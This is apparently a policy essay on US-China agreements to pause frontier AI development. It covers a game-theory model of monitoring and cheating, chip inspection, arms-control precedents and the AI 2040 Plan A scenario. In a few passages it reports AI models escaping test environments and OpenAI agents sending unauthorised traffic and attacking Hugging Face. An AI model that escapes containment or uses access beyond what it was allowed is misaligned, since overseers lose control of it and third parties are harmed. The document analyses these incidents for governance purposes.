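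Agreement about the danger changes what people think they gain from restraint. Diplomats negotiating earlier agreements could point to Hiroshima and to the hole in the ozone layer. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that the recent escapes of AI models from their test environments are still ambiguous, remote from most people's lives and unlikely by themselves to sustain political pressure. Vermeer thinks a pause might succeed after an incident that made catastrophic risks obvious, but only if trusted organisations could turn the alarm into shared rules.

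#### How anyone would find a breach

Secret AI training does not release a gas that foreign scientists can measure. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on compute but concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The gene-edited babies of 2018 may be a closer parallel, since outsiders learned of them through records and publicity. The public likewise learned about the Hugging Face incident when OpenAI disclosed it, but a company breaking a pacing rule would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

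Mauricio Baker, whose study of nuclear inspection Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful. He argues that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods and institutions before they need them.

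## What an agreement between rivals would need

Counting chips helps an agreement only if a country that catches its rival cheating can still respond. In his paper on agreements between rival countries, Gan works out how good the inspection would have to be, how much each country would pay for it, and how long the two could maintain a pause.

### What both countries gain by stopping together

In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 29% if the leading country pauses alone for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety. If both countries pause for those 12 months, the risk is 27%, so the follower's participation reduces it only slightly in the first year. The follower's participation matters because it lets the leader pause for longer without losing its lead. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months cuts it to 2.3%.

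These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If both countries go on to finish, a shared 24-month pause still leaves a 79% risk, largely because the follower's safety research is weaker. An agreement that stops research without improving the follower's safety work might achieve little.

In Gan's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. Of the 1.5 difference, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. But a country that advances secretly while its rival pauses gets 3.2, so without monitoring both would cheat. The most either country would spend on monitoring is 1.5, the amount it gains when both pause instead of racing.

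### How monitoring deters a secret advance

A country will hesitate to cheat only if it expects its rival to respond. Suppose one country discovers that the other has been advancing its AI. If the first country restarts its own development, it recovers a share of strategic control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of a catastrophe, and takes on 0.8 in extra spending and danger. Its threat to restart is credible because it would gain more than it lost.

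The discovery also has to come in time. If p is the chance that it does, a country that cheats can expect

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

because it ends up in a race if its rival finds out and wins full control if its rival does not. This equals the 2.5 from keeping the agreement when p is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if most secret programmes would succeed.

Gan assumes that evidence of a secret programme turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within w months is

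1 − e^(−mw)

When the pause starts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has 12 months to find out and respond. A 32% chance of finding out in that time requires an average of about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, an amount Gan chose for illustration. A country that gains 1.5 from the agreement will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Since 0.032 is below 0.056, both countries can accept the agreement and keep to it.

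A government might want much more certainty than this. By the same formula, spending the whole gain on monitoring would give a 49% chance of catching a secret programme in time. A 90% chance would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. The agreement works in the model because a government that weighs the odds decides not to cheat, so it offers little protection against a leader who is reckless or badly informed.

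Even with enough monitoring, two governments that expect each other to cheat will both race. An agreement can hold when Gan's condition is met, but the governments may still not reach one.

### Why time runs out

During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But both countries keep adding chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so after a year each country has four times as much, and a secret programme started then can do research twice as fast. The follower needs less time to catch up, so inspectors have to find evidence more often to keep the chance of discovery at 32%.

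| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Findings needed each month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff drops below 1.0 at month 18.9, when catch-up time reaches 6.9 months. From then on, a country would rather race than bear the burdens of the agreement. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burdens would be more than either country would accept.

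A fixed deadline for detecting violations can therefore become unsafe even if inspectors always meet it. Suppose an agreement requires inspectors to detect any violation within a year. If the follower starts a secret programme in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower has already been ahead for more than a month. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier end to the pause.

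He also points out that the game treats a country as having lost once its rival passes its paused models, but in his simulation a leader overtaken during a 36-month wait still finishes the takeoff first. The deadline at month 18.9 therefore matters only if a country can use a temporary lead to do something decisive. If only finishing first counts, the follower has no reason to cheat in this example.

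### What changes the deadline

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The compute percentages apply Gan's square-root rule to his figures for research speed.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
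| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 55% of strategic control instead of half | 10.8 |
| Follower has 7% of the leader's compute instead of 1.7% | 8.0 |
| Follower has 18% of the leader's compute | 2.5 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. At half the price, the agreement lasts until too little of the 36-month pause remains for a secret programme to catch up. Shared safety research also helps, because it makes the pause safer and so gives both countries more to lose by breaking it. A slower takeoff makes almost no difference. If takeoff takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the deadline moves only to month 19.1.

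The follower's compute is the most worrying factor for an agreement with China. At Gan's figure for the cost of monitoring, the agreement would last roughly eight months if China has about a sixteenth of America's compute, and less if it has a ninth. An American government could not count on the agreement lasting 18.9 months, and it would have strong reason to invest in making inspection cheaper before negotiating.

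An agreement could also limit new chips, a remedy that Gan does not test. Catch-up time falls during the pause only because compute grows, so limiting new chips would slow the fall or stop it. Chipmakers would object strongly, and inspectors would have to watch chip factories as well as data centres.

Widening the American lead before seeking an agreement, as Amodei plans, would give the United States more time to answer a secret Chinese advance. But if a wider lead also makes China expect a smaller share of power, China gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. Raising the leader's share of strategic control from 45% to 60% moves the deadline from month 25.7 to month 2.9.

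Cooperation also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In Gan's game, a race carries a 40% risk. At the 80% used in his simulation, the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. At 28%, the threat is credible from the first day, but the agreement is worth so little that neither country would pay for monitoring after month 0.1.

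### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to do four things, each requiring different access: find every large data centre, confirm that nobody uses the declared ones for hidden work, check that the declared work is what the company says it is, and test the resulting models.

Sales records, electricity use and satellite pictures can help rivals find each other's data centres. Proving that no others exist is much harder, because inspectors can visit every site a country shows them and still miss a hidden one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this as one of the main challenges for an AI agreement.

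In Gan's main example, a secret programme needs only about 0.9% of the leader's compute. If China has between a sixteenth and a ninth of America's compute, it would have to hide 8% to 14% of its own chips. Inspectors could miss a few smuggled servers without endangering the agreement, but they would have to find any major cluster.

Inspectors inside a declared data centre could check things that are not visible from outside. They could count chips, read the records of what ran on them and compare those records with the company's code and training data. According to The Indian Express, Amodei says embedded evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

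Inspectors cannot police ideas, so a researcher could think of a better training method during a pause, test it in a small experiment and save it for later. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether staff were using an existing model for permitted safety work or to prepare the next one, because both require much the same knowledge.

An inspector could find evidence of a violation without recognising what it meant. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from the agents that later attacked Hugging Face in May 2026, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers had full access to their own systems and no reason to protect a rival's secret. A foreign inspector would have less access, and the country under suspicion would have every reason to offer an innocent explanation.

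Gan's model assumes that every finding is true and public, so it leaves out disputes over findings. Governments already have such disputes, as when China contested American agencies' accusation that its developers had carried out malicious distillation. An agreement would need a way to settle them within the few months before the follower could catch up.

Inspection can also expose a country's secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the true cost may be higher. An inspector who can read a company's training code can take its methods home, which would help the follower catch up and shorten the time that the inspection was supposed to protect.

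### The American and Soviet precedent

Rivals have accepted this kind of exposure before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this precedent against the view that competing countries cannot check each other.

The two governments also understood that detecting violations was not enough. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment separated three problems: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI agreement would face the same three problems, with less time for each.

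Earlier treaties avoided some of the difficulty by covering only what a rival could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. It did not cover underground tests, which they could not detect that way. A similar AI treaty might limit large training runs in declared data centres but not smaller experiments. The small estimated effect of Anthropic's training delay suggests that such a treaty could leave out a great deal.

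### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei's four levels, from a ban on plainly dangerous uses to a full pause, differ in how much inspection they need and how much each country gives up.

A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons needs little access to a rival's data centres, because each government has its own reasons to enforce it at home. Testing before release would require some exchange of methods and results. China already requires most new public models to be registered with the government and pass a series of tests (Chan, 2026, *China is scared of AI*), although these rules are aimed mainly at political and social risks. Neither the ban nor the testing would slow research inside companies.

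A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would slow frontier development, but it would be hard to check. Amodei models it on SALT, the negotiations in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped certain nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way a satellite counts missiles. Governments could instead limit the compute used for research, which auditors inside a company can measure. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", and a company that found a more efficient method could speed up without using more chips.

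A full pause would require rivals to give up more than a speed limit would, but it may be easier to verify, because any large training run that inspectors found for a stronger model would be a violation. A speed limit is politically easier but could produce more disputes, since inspectors would have to establish how fast a company was improving its models and then argue about whether that was too fast.

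Amodei raises the possibility of a global pause but calls an agreement on one "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, sets out what a full agreement could look like in a scenario called Plan A, which the group describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

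In Gan's summary of the timetable, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent.

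Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the Plan A scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime its "linchpin" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the regime is meant to let both countries take the time they need to become confident in their systems without fearing that the other is cutting corners. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan as "basically just an arms control deal" and says work on aligning and controlling AI would continue throughout.

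Transparency would make secret work harder to hide. It would also spread safety knowledge to the country that has less of it, which Gan finds makes an agreement last longer. But it would spread knowledge about capabilities too, which would hurt a leading country that relies on its head start to respond to cheating. The harm would be smaller if both countries were already at the same level.

Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than any agreement in Gan's main examples, where monitoring covers less than three years even at half the cost. The comparison is rough, because Gan's pause starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's starts much later, near the end of Gan's takeoff. But growing compute would still be a problem. If each country's compute doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and a secret programme launched in the last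 year could move very fast. Plan A would need much cheaper inspection than Gan assumes, a limit on new chips, or some other way to keep a country from gaining by a violation.

The plan does leave six years to prepare between the agreement and the pause. It also puts the international agreement before serious regulation at home, although Lifland and colleagues now say the reverse order may be better. If the American government had already learned to audit its own companies, it would know what to ask of Chinese companies and could offer China the same access.

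Some critics reject the reason for the plan. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that anyone who wants the growth AI could bring must first avoid the risks. A government could want an agreement without believing catastrophe is inevitable, but Gan's results suggest that it will pay for inspection only if it thinks a race is quite dangerous.

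### Where the United States and China stand

The American and Chinese governments planned to discuss the safety risks of frontier AI in mid-September 2026, and the subject could also come up at a summit between Trump and Xi on 24 September, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Chip policy has since moved towards confrontation, with the American rule on rented compute in November.

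In its public statements, China asks for a part in writing the rules. The *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and warned that shutting the country out of AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The Chinese case for cooperation therefore includes the danger of losing control, but that is far from accepting a limit on speed. The newspaper also treats the chip restrictions as proof that the American offer is insincere.

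Chan doubts that China sees a reason to slow down. Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement, but they have less compute and are progressing more slowly, so they believe a takeoff is a long way off. Policymakers in Beijing seem to agree, and care more about secure supply chains and wider use of AI. If Chan is right, American chip controls make the danger look more distant to the government whose cooperation Amodei wants, because they hold Chinese companies back.

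He does see some common ground. Beijing has begun to pay more attention to a few large-scale threats, including cyberattacks, and both countries fear systems that escape control. Those fears fit the lower levels of Amodei's scheme better than they fit a pause.

Evidence about accidents might change what China wants. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower hurries to overtake it. In the model, this outcome ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its supply of chips is cut. The newspaper complains that Amodei's first essay gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

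Gan's model supports chip controls more strongly, because a slower follower leaves the leader more time to respond. But he assumes each government's view of the danger stays fixed, and shared incident data might change that view. The United States would lose little by sharing a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents escaped, though American companies would have to reveal some of their own failures to a competitor.

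Rivals could keep an agreement without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, in which each country relies on confidence that the other is also constrained. Gan's two countries also distrust each other, but they keep their agreement because each expects the other to notice a violation and restart development in time. For now, neither government could justify that expectation, because American and Chinese officials cannot inspect data centres in each other's countries.
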